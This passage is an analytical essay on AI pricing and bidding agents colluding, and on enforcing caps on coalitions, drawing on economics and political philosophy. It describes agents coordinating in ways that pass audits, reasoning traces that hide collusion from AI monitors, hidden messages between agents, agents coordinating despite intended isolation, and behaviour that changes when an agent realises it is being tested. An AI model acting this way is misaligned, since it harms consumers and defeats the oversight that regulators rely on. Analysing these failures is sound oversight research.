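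The 2025 paper shows that it isn't enough to compare the grower's profit with what she would have made at the single best fixed price. One seller can manipulate another's algorithm into charging high prices for much of the time, so that both earn more than they would under competition and both still pass this weaker test.

The audit's main weakness is that it depends on costs, which the auditor may not know. If the grower's tomatoes cost $2.80 a kilo instead of $2, she would make $6 a day at either price, and at any higher cost $3 would be the better choice. She passes if her prices make sense for any cost the auditor considers possible, so an auditor who thinks tomatoes might cost $2.90 would miss her overcharging. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow and accurate range for their costs,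 but passed when the range went far above the true figure.

This problem may be easier to solve with personal agents, because a grower's agent probably knows what she pays for seed, water and fuel. If the auditor could see those records, it could check her prices against her real costs. She might still pass the audit by having her agent ignore information that would have led it to set a lower price.

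The audit would not detect the water bloc. A resident who votes to reserve the reservoir for a group she belongs to has done the best she can for herself, whatever everyone else does, so neither she nor the other 500 have any regret.

### Agents that look innocent one at a time

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues proved that bidding agents can coordinate so that the seller loses money, while each agent's bids look exactly as they would under competition. Similarly, if two coins always land the same way up, each still looks fair when tossed alone. A test that examines only one agent's prices or bids therefore can't detect the coordination. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest agents, it also flags 5% of coordinating ones, however much data it uses.

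The result doesn't contradict the robust screens of Chassang and colleagues, which compare each bid with the other bids in the same auction. The proof doesn't cover regret audits either, because they don't test price levels. But Xu and colleagues argue that these audits may also fail if honest agents' bids already vary a lot for no visible reason.

Agents might coordinate like this without intending to, because they run on the same model. Xu and colleagues had twenty models from nineteen developers bid in a simulated auction, with three different prompts for each model. They then removed everything in the bids that visible features of the auction could explain and checked whether the remainders moved together. The correlation was +0.053 between agents built on the same model and +0.0001 between agents built on different models.

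A correlation of 0.053 is very small, meaning that less than 0.3% of the unexplained variation in one agent's bids matches variation in the other's. It ranged from −0.05 to +0.17 across developers. Under the strictest analysis, it was clearly above zero at only one of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. The correlation weakened as the temperature rose, so a regulator might reduce it by requiring more randomness. On this evidence, the 464 residents whose agents share a provider wouldn't form a bloc by accident, at least in an auction.

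Independently developed models may behave more alike on other tasks. Xu and colleagues cite a study of forecasting in which the errors of three such models had correlations of almost 0.8. They suggest that forecasts have a right answer that all good models approach, while there are many sensible ways to bid. It is unclear whether voting on the reservoir would be more like forecasting or bidding.

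One way to look for collusion is to compare agents' behavior in pairs. This works well in simulations, where honest agents act independently, but real bidders' behavior is often correlated for innocent reasons. Using 24 days of data from the Ethereum auction, Xu and colleagues found that to limit false alarms to 5% of apparently independent pairs, a test would have to ignore correlations below about 0.5, and perhaps below 0.8. Using data from a longer period didn't lower that threshold. If the effect of a shared model were the same size in this auction as elsewhere, it would be about a tenth of the smallest effect the test could detect.

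Testing every pair for collusion would also produce many false alarms. Thirty growers make 435 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 22 pairs even if every grower were honest. The town's 1,000 agents make 499,500 pairs, so the same test would flag about 25,000 even if every agent were honest. This is one reason to count independent decision-makers instead of looking for conspirators.

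### What the agents write down

Unlike human cartel members, many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. An enforcer could search this reasoning for plans to keep prices high.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices in simulated markets of two or three sellers. They compared the influences and intentions each model described in its reasoning with what its prices showed. They found no significant link between how accurate a model's reasoning was and how much it colluded, but with only nine models, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

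Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most. In markets with two sellers, it gained 98% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. Its reasoning was a poor guide to what influenced its prices, but it included an explicit intention to cooperate. GPT-5 gained 56%, although its reasoning gave the most accurate account of what influenced its prices. Mistral 7B, a small open-source model, gained 18% and never wrote about cooperating. An enforcer who searched for cooperative language would therefore have caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 but missed Mistral 7B.

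A model's written reasoning can also stay the same while its behaviour changes. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes an experiment in which researchers altered the internal activity of a small DeepSeek model. Its pricing went from almost competitive to a level that earned 78% of the profit from perfect collusion. Seven AI models, including the same DeepSeek model, read the reasoning, and none detected the change. The intervention was artificial, and a model that learned to collude in the ordinary way might mention it in its reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that a model's written reasoning need not reflect what drives its prices.

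The paper proposes that agents must pass tests in simulated markets before they can set real prices. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hartline and colleagues are more doubtful about this kind of testing, because testers can try only a small fraction of the situations an agent will meet. They also mention Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests and then polluted far more on the road.

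Messages between agents are better evidence of an agreement than their private reasoning, but an enforcer may not find them, because agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. An enforcer also cannot assume that agents without an official channel are not in contact. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated in July 2026, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another.

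### Coordination, agreement and harm

An enforcer who suspects the growers has to find out whether their agents coordinate, whether they agreed to do so, and whether the coordination harms anyone. Some of these can be true without the others. Agents that share a model may coordinate without agreeing to anything. In the vending-machine simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on a minimum price and then immediately undercut it, so there was an agreement but hardly any coordination. The eighty roof buyers agree and coordinate, but most people would say they do no harm.

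Speed mostly makes it harder to tell whether agents are coordinating. Thirty human growers who all raised their prices in the same minute would almost certainly have spoken to each other, but thirty agents that read the same frost warning might do it within a second without any contact. Fast markets produce more data, and agents might make as many bids in a week as Japanese builders made in years, but that data is of limited use if honest agents also change their prices together.

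Full records could make up for some of this. With a saved copy of a grower's agent and everything it saw on a given day, an enforcer could run the agent again with a neighbour's price changed and see what it would have charged, which is impossible with a human grower. If the agent would have charged $3 whatever the neighbour did, it probably wasn't coordinating with him. Tran and Yu's test for punishment worked in much the same way. Lee and Park also suggest such tests, but warn that an agent might behave differently if it realised it was being tested.

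Records would help most in showing whether agents agreed. An offer to hold at $3 and a reply accepting it would prove that they had, and agents' logs could preserve both word for word. But there would be many messages to check. If the town's 1,000 agents negotiated as often as those in the Healdsburg trial, they would hold about 48,500 sessions a month. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 1,600 hours, so the town would need ten full-time readers or an AI system it trusted to do the reading. If agents had coordinated only by watching each other's prices, even a complete record would contain no agreement.

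Records are least useful for deciding whether coordination does harm. They could show what tomatoes cost to grow and what shoppers paid for them, which is enough to estimate how much the growers overcharged, but not whether a roofer deserves $10,000 for a roof or whether 501 residents should be allowed to keep the reservoir for themselves. The agents' speed leaves less time to make those judgements before the harm is done, though it doesn't make them harder.

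Who can see the records also matters. Chassang and Kawai note that governments publish bids for transparency, and that this helps cartels check whether their members have kept to the deal. If the town published every agent's sales, the growers could spot a member who broke their deal as easily as the enforcer could spot the collusion. The town would do better to show the records only to the enforcer, but the enforcer would then know what every resident buys, sells and asks her agent to do.

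## Does enforcing a cap require the central power it is meant to prevent?

In the 2010 LessWrong exchange about whether AIs would fuse, one commenter met the idea of a commission to keep them apart with an old British joke: "Why is there only one Monopolies and Mergers Commission?" The joke contains an argument that applies to any cap on alliances:

1. To end a breach of the cap, an enforcer must be stronger than any coalition that might commit one.
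2. A breach can happen at any time, so the enforcer must be permanent.
3. Whoever can break up any coalition can also do other things to people, so the enforcer's power must be general.
4. A permanent body that is stronger than every coalition, and can use its strength for any purpose, dominates everyone.

If the first three premises are true, the town can't enforce a cap without creating the kind of power it wanted to prevent.

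The UK's Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which had that name from 1973 to 1999, had limited power. It investigated cases that others referred to it, and a government minister usually decided what to do about its findings. Enforcement can also be divided between bodies, as it is between the two federal antitrust agencies in the US. But both agencies depend on the same courts and, in the end, the same police, and the argument that a cap requires central power is about whoever has the final say.

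### Three small blocs against a larger one

Suppose the town caps every coalition at 5% of the town's total strength, which could mean guards, money or votes. If all 1,000 residents have equal strength, a lawful coalition can have up to 50 members. Now suppose one coalition ignores the cap and grows to 120 members, or 12%.

Suppose a population of 1,000 has a cap of 5%, so a lawful bloc can have at most 50 members, and one bloc has grown to between 100 and 150. Three lawful blocs of 50 can outweigh it, but they have to act together, because the offender would defeat them one at a time. While they do, they are an alliance of 15%, which is three times the cap and larger than the bloc they are fighting. The same is true for other numbers, because any group that outweighs an offender is larger than the offender, which is already larger than the cap.

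The town could exempt alliances that form only to break up an offender. That would make the three blocs lawful but no weaker, and the next bloc of 150 would also claim to have formed to stop an offender.

An alliance with 15% of the town is still far from ruling it. The 730 residents on neither side could combine against the three blocs if they had to. The later an enforcer acts, the stronger it has to be. Two lawful blocs can outweigh an offender with 6% of the town, but outweighing one with 30% takes seven blocs, which together hold 35%. Agents leave little time to act early, because a bloc that recruits one resident a second grows from 50 members to 120 in just over a minute and has a majority in seven and a half minutes.

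### When defence is easier than attack

The calculation assumes that the larger side always wins. If people can defend what they have more cheaply than others can take it, they may need only a fraction k of the attacker's strength. A bloc at the cap c can then hold off an offender of strength s by itself if

ks ≤ c.

If k is a third, holding off an offender that has 12% takes only 4%. A single lawful bloc can supply that, so nobody has to break the cap.

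| Fraction k that defenders need | Largest offender that one bloc with 5% can hold off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 1/2 | 10% |
| 1/3 | 15% |
| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1/10 | 50% |

The value of k depends on what the offender wants. Breaking modern encryption takes vastly more computing power than applying it, so for secrets k is close to zero. For water from a shared reservoir, a voting rule can set k. If changing the shares takes 80% of the votes, 201 residents can stop the other 799, which makes k about a quarter. They don't need an alliance, because each can vote no independently.

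However, breaking up an offender is harder than holding it off, because when the lawful blocs attack, the offender gets the defender's advantage. With k at a third, breaking up the bloc of 120 takes more than 36% of the town's strength, so eight lawful blocs must act together. Easier defence therefore makes a cap less necessary and harder to enforce.

Defenders may be able to deter an attack without being able to win. Liberty Matters' *Anarchy and Violence* (2013) argues that private security firms would seldom fight each other, because each could inflict heavy losses on the other unless one had a large advantage. This holds even if many hired fighters enjoy violence, as long as few are willing to be shot. Drones can't be deterred by the risk of being shot, so a bloc that used them would have to consider only the financial cost.

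### Hobbes, Nozick and the strongest protector

Thomas Hobbes made much the same argument as the joke in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that promises are only words unless force backs them, so people who want peace must hand their power to a sovereign, either one person or an assembly. If people then find the sovereign too strong, they need a stronger power to restrain it, but that power becomes the new sovereign and needs a third power above it, and so on without end. Hobbes concluded that people should accept one sovereign with unlimited power. John Locke objected in 1689 that people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes would not think it safe to be eaten by lions.

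Alfred Cuzán, in *Revisiting "Do We Ever Really Get Out of Anarchy?"*, draws on Hobbes to reach a different conclusion, that government only replaces one kind of anarchy with another. Suppose the town's enforcer is a committee of five. No higher authority makes the five keep their agreements with each other. If they keep them anyway, at least some rules can hold among people who have no superior.

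In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined people without a sovereign who buy protection from private agencies. When two agencies disagree about a dispute between their clients, he thought only three outcomes were worth considering. One agency may win every fight, so the loser's clients move to the winner. Each may win near its own headquarters, so people move house or change agencies until each agency has its own territory. Or they may be evenly matched and agree to obey a common court because fighting costs too much. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system, although nobody planned it.

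Nozick thought protection tends towards monopoly because its value depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Suppose 600 residents use one agency and 400 use another, and the larger always wins. A client of the smaller agency has protection against only 399 of the other 999 residents. If a hundred of its clients leave, those who stay have protection against only 299, so they have even more reason to leave. Essential Scholars (2023), in a summary of Nozick's argument, adds that agencies might also merge, for efficiency if they usually agreed or to avoid more fighting if they often fought.

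Nozick welcomed this result because it meant that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. It is less welcome in the town, because if the town hired several private enforcers so that none could dominate, it would have to stop residents from leaving the weaker ones, which would itself require an enforcer.

Nozick also expected the dominant agency to protect people who weren't its clients, because it would be morally required to. James Dale Davidson objected that monopolies don't normally behave this way and that Nozick gave no reason to expect it.

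Nozick suggested that if a protection agency began to rob people, other agencies might unite against it or people might boycott its clients. He doubted that a boycott would work, because clients might hide which agency they used or find its extra protection worth the inconvenience. But he noted that an openly aggressive agency would get no voluntary help, whereas many people obey a state and pay its taxes because they believe they should. The strength of a cap's enforcer could also depend on people believing they should cooperate. If guards and taxpayers cooperate only while the enforcer does its job, it might be stronger than any bloc when it enforces the cap but weaker than many blocs when it abuses its position.

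### Can enforcers cooperate without colluding?

The economist David Friedman, who favours private agencies over a state, thinks these agencies could do without Nozick's common court. In *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), he describes each pair of agencies agreeing in advance on a private court, which may differ from pair to pair. If one agency's guards find that a burglar is another agency's client, the two agencies take the case to their agreed court instead of fighting. The bargaining rests on threats, but Friedman expects it to become stable, much as national borders don't move half a mile whenever one country becomes a little richer.

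Tyler Cowen, another economist, argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that agencies like these would collude. He defended the argument two years later in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, pointing out that a shopper doesn't care whether her supermarket is in a price war with another one, but she does care whether other protection agencies respect her agency's decisions. Agencies therefore need to belong to a network that can punish outlaws. The network could use the same punishment on a member that refused to join a cartel, or on a newcomer that undercut one. It could then divide the country into exclusive territories and collect taxes, which would make it a government.

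Friedman had replied to the 1992 article in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). By Cowen's account, he argued that outlaws would lose their customers even if no network attacked them, and that there would be too many agencies for collusion to be easy. He also thought that what prevents a military coup is mostly restraint within the men with guns. (If the guns are on drones under an AI's control, that restraint has to come from whoever trained the AI.)

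Cowen answered that an outlaw agency might do well by promising never to hand over its guilty clients, so somebody would have to act against it. He also thought counting agencies was a mistake, because a country can have many police forces and still have only a few bodies that make final decisions. If there were too many agencies to collude, there would also be too many to cooperate in punishing outlaws.

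Bryan Caplan had already found a gap in this reasoning in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993). People boycott a thief out of self-interest, because anyone who deals with him may be his next victim. But an agency that boycotts a competitor for refusing to join a cartel gives up profitable business, and most of the benefit goes to the rest of the industry. Caplan called this an altruistic boycott. So a network might be able to suppress outlaws but not enforce a cartel.

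Caplan later developed the point with Edward Stringham in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003), which distinguishes cooperation that enforces itself from cooperation that doesn't. The paper also cites networks that couldn't keep their members. In the 1850s, some New England banks found the rules of a club run by the Suffolk Bank of Boston too strict, and many of the club's banks moved to a rival when it opened in 1858.

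Caplan's distinction helps people who want law without a state, but it is a problem for a size cap. Suppose the bloc of 120, which has robbed nobody, offers a grower $10 a day more for her tomatoes than anyone else does. If she refuses, she loses $10 a day and makes the town very slightly safer, mostly for other people's benefit. Boycotting a bloc for its size is therefore altruistic, at least until the bloc becomes large enough to threaten the people who trade with it. Agents that could organise such a boycott could probably organise a cartel too.

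Cowen and Sutter (1999) argue more broadly in *The Costs of Cooperation* that the conditions that help people provide public goods also support business cartels and racial discrimination.

Replying to Caplan and Stringham in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) accept that agencies need more organisation to collude than to arbitrate, but they think arbitration already takes a good deal of it. A network has to decide who belongs, who judges disputes, which rules apply and when to expel a member. Its members could then vote to keep out a new agency by refusing to arbitrate with it. The new agency would have to fight over every dispute or keep giving in, and neither would attract clients.

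A member of an ordinary cartel gains by cheating, but a member that made a fair deal with Young Guns might lose clients to agencies that refused to. The network could also expel such a member, or stop hiring any arbitrator who worked for outsiders. A majority of members could use similar methods to force a minority to change its laws, for example by threatening to expel an agency that let its clients use drugs.

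Cowen and Sutter give two examples of organisations that followed this path. Medieval merchants formed guilds partly to organise boycotts of princes who seized their goods, and the guilds often went on to keep out competitors. American colleges set up the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) in the early 1900s to make football less violent. In 1952 it adopted measures to punish colleges that paid their players, and a rival association failed to weaken this cartel. Colleges began to pay athletes directly only about seventy years later, after courts outside the network intervened. The Supreme Court ruled against the NCAA in an antitrust case in 2021, and a court approved a settlement in 2025.

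These examples show that an organisation for keeping order can become a cartel, but not how often it does. Benson (1999), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance*, agrees that the institutions people develop to govern themselves can also help those who are good at violence to organise extortion. Friedman doubts that a hundred agencies could negotiate a single agreement. He meant this as a limit on how good private law could be, but it would also limit collusion. AI agents might remove this obstacle, however, because they can negotiate quickly and easily.

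### A strong state with a narrow job

Robin Hanson proposed a compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000). Private agencies would supply courts and policing, and a central government would only defend the country and keep the agencies from colluding. Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers without much coordinated action against them. But he thought even a small chance of a successful conspiracy would put most people off fully private law.

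One objection is that a government limited to defence and antitrust wouldn't stay that limited. Hanson replied that public opinion roughly limits what governments do, and that the public might come to see those two functions as the only legitimate ones. He added that if opinion always drifts towards larger government, then fully private law would also lead to larger government.

The *ordoliberals*, a group of German economists and lawyers led by the economist Walter Eucken and the jurist Franz Böhm, had worked out a similar idea in more detail in the 1930s and 1940s. They wanted a state that was strong enough to keep private power dispersed but left production and prices to the market. Böhm later described competition as the most ingenious instrument in history for taking power away from people.

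Ordnungspolitisches Portal's *Fathers of regulatory policy* reproduces an ordoliberal argument that cartels are not just their members' business. The members give up their own freedom to compete, usually to their advantage, but they also interfere with the freedom of people outside the contract.

In *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation* (German 1949, English 2006), Eucken argues that sellers everywhere try to escape competition. Three bakers in a thirteenth-century town, for instance, could agree to act as a monopoly. Such groups then gain influence over the law and use it to strengthen their position.

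According to Böhm, whom Eucken quotes, German business associations had replaced much of the state's commercial law with their own terms, and their arbitration tribunals punished members who broke cartel rules in what amounted to private criminal trials. This closely resembles Cowen's colluding network. But German courts had upheld cartel contracts since 1897, so the tribunals had state backing, which Cowen's agencies would lack.

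Eucken wanted an independent monopoly office, which he considered as indispensable as the Supreme Court. It would answer only to the law and sit outside the economics ministry, where interest groups had more influence. It would break up avoidable monopolies and make unavoidable ones, such as a city's gas supplier, behave as if they had competitors.

Eucken rejected state ownership because the supervisors would then have their own interest in the monopoly. At a meeting of liberal thinkers in 1947, he said that a finance minister always has a clear conscience about monopoly prices because he sets them for the taxpayer, not himself. Kolev and Horn translated the notes of that talk in *Walter Eucken on Competitive Order at the Founding Meeting*. Eucken also didn't think it helped to put workers' representatives on a monopoly's governing bodies. Germany tried this in the coal industry after 1919,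 and coal workers often supported higher prices in return for higher wages.

He did not expect the office to succeed by itself. He thought monopolies that control large parts of an economy have too much political influence for the state to supervise them, as Germany had found with its cartel regulation of 1923. So he also wanted to change the patents, import restrictions, taxes and company law that helped monopolies to form, which would leave the office with only a few cases.

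The town could follow the same advice by giving members a right to leave their coalitions and banning pledges against rival alliances. If these rules kept most alliances small, the enforcer might seldom face a bloc with more than 6% of the town's strength, and it could be much weaker than an enforcer that had to be ready for a bloc with 30%.

### Capturing the enforcer

Coalitions would have reason to try to control even a small, independent enforcement office. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by having the regulator keep out new competitors. A bloc just under the cap would similarly benefit from an enforcer that was strict with everyone else.

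An enforcer could also make domination easier. Without one, a bloc needs 501 votes to control the town. If a committee of five decides which alliances break the cap, the bloc may need to win over only three people.

Suppose a proposal has 450 votes for and 550 against. The committee that enforces the cap announces that 200 of the opponents belong to a secret alliance and cancels their votes, so the proposal passes by 450 to 350. The committee has used only the power it needs to enforce the cap. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that the decision was dishonest, because methods that group agents by their behaviour do make mistakes. If the committee relies on an AI system to read the agents' messages, whoever trained that system may also be able to influence the result, and the likely suppliers are the few providers whose agents the committee is supposed to watch.

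Germany followed part of Eucken's advice. Its Federal Cartel Office opened in 1958, but the economics minister can overrule the office's decisions to block mergers. In 2002 the office blocked the energy company E.ON from taking over Ruhrgas, the country's largest gas supplier, and the ministry allowed the deal. Eucken would presumably have disapproved, but an office that nobody can overrule is closer to Hobbes's sovereign, so a town worried about its enforcer might want an override too.

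### The weakest premise

It is hard to avoid giving the enforcer general power. Eucken's office would have had only one job, but it would have inspected companies' costs, set their prices, rewritten their contracts and forced them to accept customers. The committee of five could decide any vote in town by choosing whom to count as an alliance. Public opinion might restrain it, as Hanson hoped, and guards might refuse to help it. But an enforcer with drones would need fewer people's cooperation, so it would have less to fear from losing it.

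Whether an enforcer must be stronger than any offender depends on what it has to do. If residents can easily defend themselves, or a voting rule lets each of them refuse separately, nobody has to be stronger than the offender. But if somebody has to break up a large existing bloc by force, they must be stronger than the bloc, and easy defence makes their task harder.

The weakest of the three claims is that the enforcer must be permanent. The three lawful blocs of 50 need to act as one only until they have broken up the bloc of 120. They can then separate again, and the town will have had an alliance of 15% for perhaps an hour. If the three abused their position during that hour, the 730 uninvolved residents could form a larger alliance against them. The town does need a lasting ability to notice offenders and assemble a force quickly, but it doesn't need to keep the force together in between.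 A standing army makes sense when people might take weeks to raise a militia, but agents might assemble an alliance in seconds.

This only works if the alliance actually dissolves. The merchant guilds and the NCAA outlived the problems that had brought their members together, and used their power for other purposes. If the three blocs' agents merged to fight, there might be no separate blocs to go back to.

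## Can a cap be enforced without a permanent central enforcer?

If lawful blocs join forces against an offender and then separate, the town needs no permanent enforcer, but it has to trust the alliance to give up power. It could instead rely on confessions and lawsuits, on rules inside the agents, on several authorities that check each other, or on a machine with only one task.

### Temporary alliances

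States have used temporary alliances in two ways. In a *balance of power*, states that feel threatened by the strongest one combine against it. Under *collective security*, every state promises in advance to act against any aggressor, even a friendly one.

The members of the League of Nations made such a promise after the First World War. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, they restricted trade with Italy but left oil off the list, partly because Britain and France wanted Italian help against Germany. Ethiopia fell within a year. A UN-backed coalition did better in 1991, when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Most of its troops then went home, although some American forces stayed in Saudi Arabia for another twelve years.

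The balance of power has often failed to stop one state from dominating all its neighbours. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the theory, held by many scholars of international relations, that no state can do this for long because the others will combine to stop it. In ancient and non-European cases, such as Assyria and the warring states of China, they found that one state repeatedly came to dominate. They suggest that some states wait for others to resist, that some join the stronger side for a share of the gains, and that it often isn't clear which of several ambitious states is the real threat.

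The town's blocs would face the same temptation to leave enforcement to others. If a bloc grew to 120 members, each lawful bloc of 50 would prefer that three others deal with it. But agents have a tool that Assyria's neighbours lacked, the conditional pledge behind the water bloc. An agent could promise to act against any bloc that exceeds the cap if enough others do so to outweigh it. Signing is safe because nobody has to fight on the weaker side. Such a pledge requires agents to mobilise, negotiate and verify on people's behalf, and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, expects them to do all three with little effort.

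The offender can still try to bribe some of the signatories. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models this problem for citizens who want to restrain a ruler. In a version with simple numbers, a ruler can take 6 from either of two groups but gains only 3, because half is wasted. He fails if both groups resist, which costs each of them 1. He therefore takes from one group and gives 1 of his 3 to the other. The favoured group gains 1 by staying quiet and loses 1 by resisting, so it doesn't resist and the ruler succeeds.

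Weingast's solution depends on the groups meeting the same ruler again and again. They agree in advance what counts as a breach, and each resists every breach as long as the other does. If one group ever stays quiet, the agreement ends and the ruler can rob both. A favoured group that takes the bribe is now 2 better off today but loses 6 in every later round. With a discount factor δ, resisting is worthwhile if

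6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ ¼.

That is a low threshold, since even two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5 to collude. Weingast applied the model to England's revolution of 1688. Many Tories had tolerated the Crown's attacks on their Whig opponents until James II turned on the Tories as well. The two parties then removed him and set written limits on what a king could do.

In the laboratory, the solution works less well. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, had students play this game for money. Repetition helped, but the leaders still tried to divide and conquer at least half the time. They also punished resistance. Among the eight-round games that leaders came to dominate, there were nine in which only the favoured player resisted the first attack. In eight of those, the leader attacked that player next. Resistance became more common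 when the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, and when the two players could privately tell each other what they intended to do. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, got the same results when each player was a group of people.

Agents could easily arrange private messages, and unlike the students they might be able to make promises they can't break. But the agents would still have to agree on what a breach is. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, consider two buyers who deal with the same seller. Only a boycott by both buyers hurts the seller enough to stop him from cheating. The buyers have different ideas of what cheating is, so neither knows when the other will join a boycott. They need a public body to decide whether each act is a breach.

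This body needs no police. In medieval Iceland, the Law Speaker stated the law but commanded nobody, and ordinary people carried out the punishments. According to Hadfield and Weingast, such a body must be neutral, and its rules must be public, clear and stable. The rules must also protect everyone whose help is needed, because people won't join boycotts that hurt them for a law that ignores their interests.

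A cap of 50 members is a clear rule, but it is often unclear which residents belong to the same alliance. The town could elect a registrar whose only power is to publish rulings on that question. If she dishonestly ruled that 200 opponents of a proposal were a secret alliance, nothing would happen to them unless other residents believed her and acted. This protection disappears if everyone's agents obey her rulings automatically, because she would then command all of them.

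The alliance might not disband after it wins. Victorious allies often fight over what they have won, as Austria and Prussia did when they went to war two years after defeating Denmark together in 1864. But NATO outlasted the Soviet Union, the enemy it was formed to resist. The town could write a time limit into the pledge, giving the alliance one hour to break up the offender. After that, the alliance would itself be in breach, and everyone else would have to act against it.

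That works only if everyone else is strong enough. If an offender has a share s of the town's strength, the alliance against it needs slightly more than s, which leaves about 1 − 2s for the residents on neither side. They can outweigh the alliance only if

1 − 2s > s, so s < ⅓.

The bloc of 120 is well below that limit. But defeating an offender with 300 members takes seven lawful blocs, and the resulting alliance of 350 faces only 350 others. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, similarly concludes that a constitution can enforce itself only if no party has a big advantage in a civil conflict. Temporary alliances can therefore keep power dispersed in a town where it already is, but they work poorly once power is concentrated.

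### Confessions, rewards and lawsuits

An alliance can't act against a breach that nobody knows about. Competition authorities find many secret cartels through leniency programs, which waive penalties for the first member to confess.

Take two growers who run a secret cartel. An investigation has a 20% chance of proving the case without a confession, and the fine is $100,000 each. The first to confess pays nothing. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first. One grower's average fine is then:

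| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| She confesses | $0 | $50,000 |

Whatever the other does, she pays less by confessing. Both therefore confess, although they would have paid less if both had kept quiet.

But the table leaves out the profits she gives up by confessing. If the cartel is worth $100 a day to her and she trusts the other grower, she does better to stay silent when the profits she expects to keep exceed the fine she expects to pay. With a 20% chance of conviction, the cartel must have more than 250 days left to run for silence to be better. The threshold rises to 1,000 days with a 50% chance and falls to about ten with a 1% chance. Leniency therefore strengthens deterrence only when growers already fear an enforcer.

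The evidence mostly supports this. If leniency helps to expose cartels, discoveries should rise soon after it begins, and if it also deters them, discoveries should later fall because fewer cartels exist. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined all the criminal cartel charges that US authorities filed over 20 years and found results consistent with both effects. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, found that when an investigation of a European cartel began, firms confessed faster in other markets where one of the same firms was also colluding, but not in the market under investigation.

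Confessions have become less common in many countries. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that leniency applications in its jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. But applications to the European Commission rose in 2024 for the fourth year running, according to A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024*. One possible cause of the decline is the growth of private lawsuits, since a firm that confesses to the authorities may still owe damages to its customers. However, PYMNTS points out that applications fell just as sharply in the US, where such lawsuits are long established. Weaker enforcement may also have contributed. According to the OECD, the number of cartel investigations has fallen by about a third since its peak early in the decade to 2024.

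Victims can bring private lawsuits without waiting for an official. In the US, victims of a cartel can recover three times their losses. If the thirty growers overcharge shoppers by $3,000 a day for a 90-day summer, the 970 shoppers lose $270,000, or about $280 each. Few people would hire a lawyer for $280, but their agents could combine the claims in seconds and sue for $810,000. Each grower would owe $27,000 after gaining $9,000, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter the cartel if the suit had more than a one in three chance of success. The cap would need an exception for the shoppers, because their coalition would include almost the whole town. The shoppers would also need a court that could make the growers pay.

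*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes adapting these methods to AI agents. The first agent to hand over its logs would escape punishment, and later ones would get smaller reductions in punishment. Other agents could earn a bounty for reporting suspicious behaviour, or could watch the market without taking part in it.

Another rule, proposed by Banerjee in 2023, needs no confession. Suppose one grower cuts her price from $3 to $2.90 and the others punish her with a price war. The town then pays her the revenue she loses in that war. Since punishment no longer hurts whoever cuts first, every grower wants to be first, and the cartel collapses. If the rule works, the town never has to pay. This is an attractive alternative to force, although somebody has to hold the money and decide what counts as punishment.

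Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might also exploit such schemes by filing false reports against competitors, or by taking turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. In one economic model, human firms have a reason to form "sacrificial" cartels in minor products, which they can confess to in order to protect more valuable ones. An agent that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may not know that it is colluding, and so would have nothing to confess. And if a principal can replace a guilty agent with a slightly altered copy, the threat of punishing the agent deters little, so the town would do better to fine the principal.

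Binding commitments are a more serious problem. Suppose each of the two growers deposits $60,000 with a program that destroys the money if she confesses. Confessing now costs her $60,000 instead of nothing if the other stays silent, and $110,000 if the other also confesses. Silence is cheaper in both cases. The town could promise to keep confessions secret, but the grower who pays no fine would be easy to identify. Merged agents have even less reason to confess, since there is no other member who might confess first. Marx and Zhou found that cartel members merged more often after Europe introduced leniency.

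A grower whose agent can't confess might do so herself if she knew about the cartel and the reward exceeded the deposit. That makes rewards for people more promising than leniency for agents. Neither would help much against the water bloc, because it recruits in public and everyone knows who its members are. Once it has 501 votes, it can also abolish the fines.

### Rules inside every agent

The town could try to prevent breaches rather than punish them, by requiring every agent to refuse to join a coalition if that would put it over the cap. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they serve. They call loyal agents that would break the law for their principals "AI henchmen." If the cap were law, a law-following agent would refuse to become a coalition's 51st member, however much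 its principal stood to gain.

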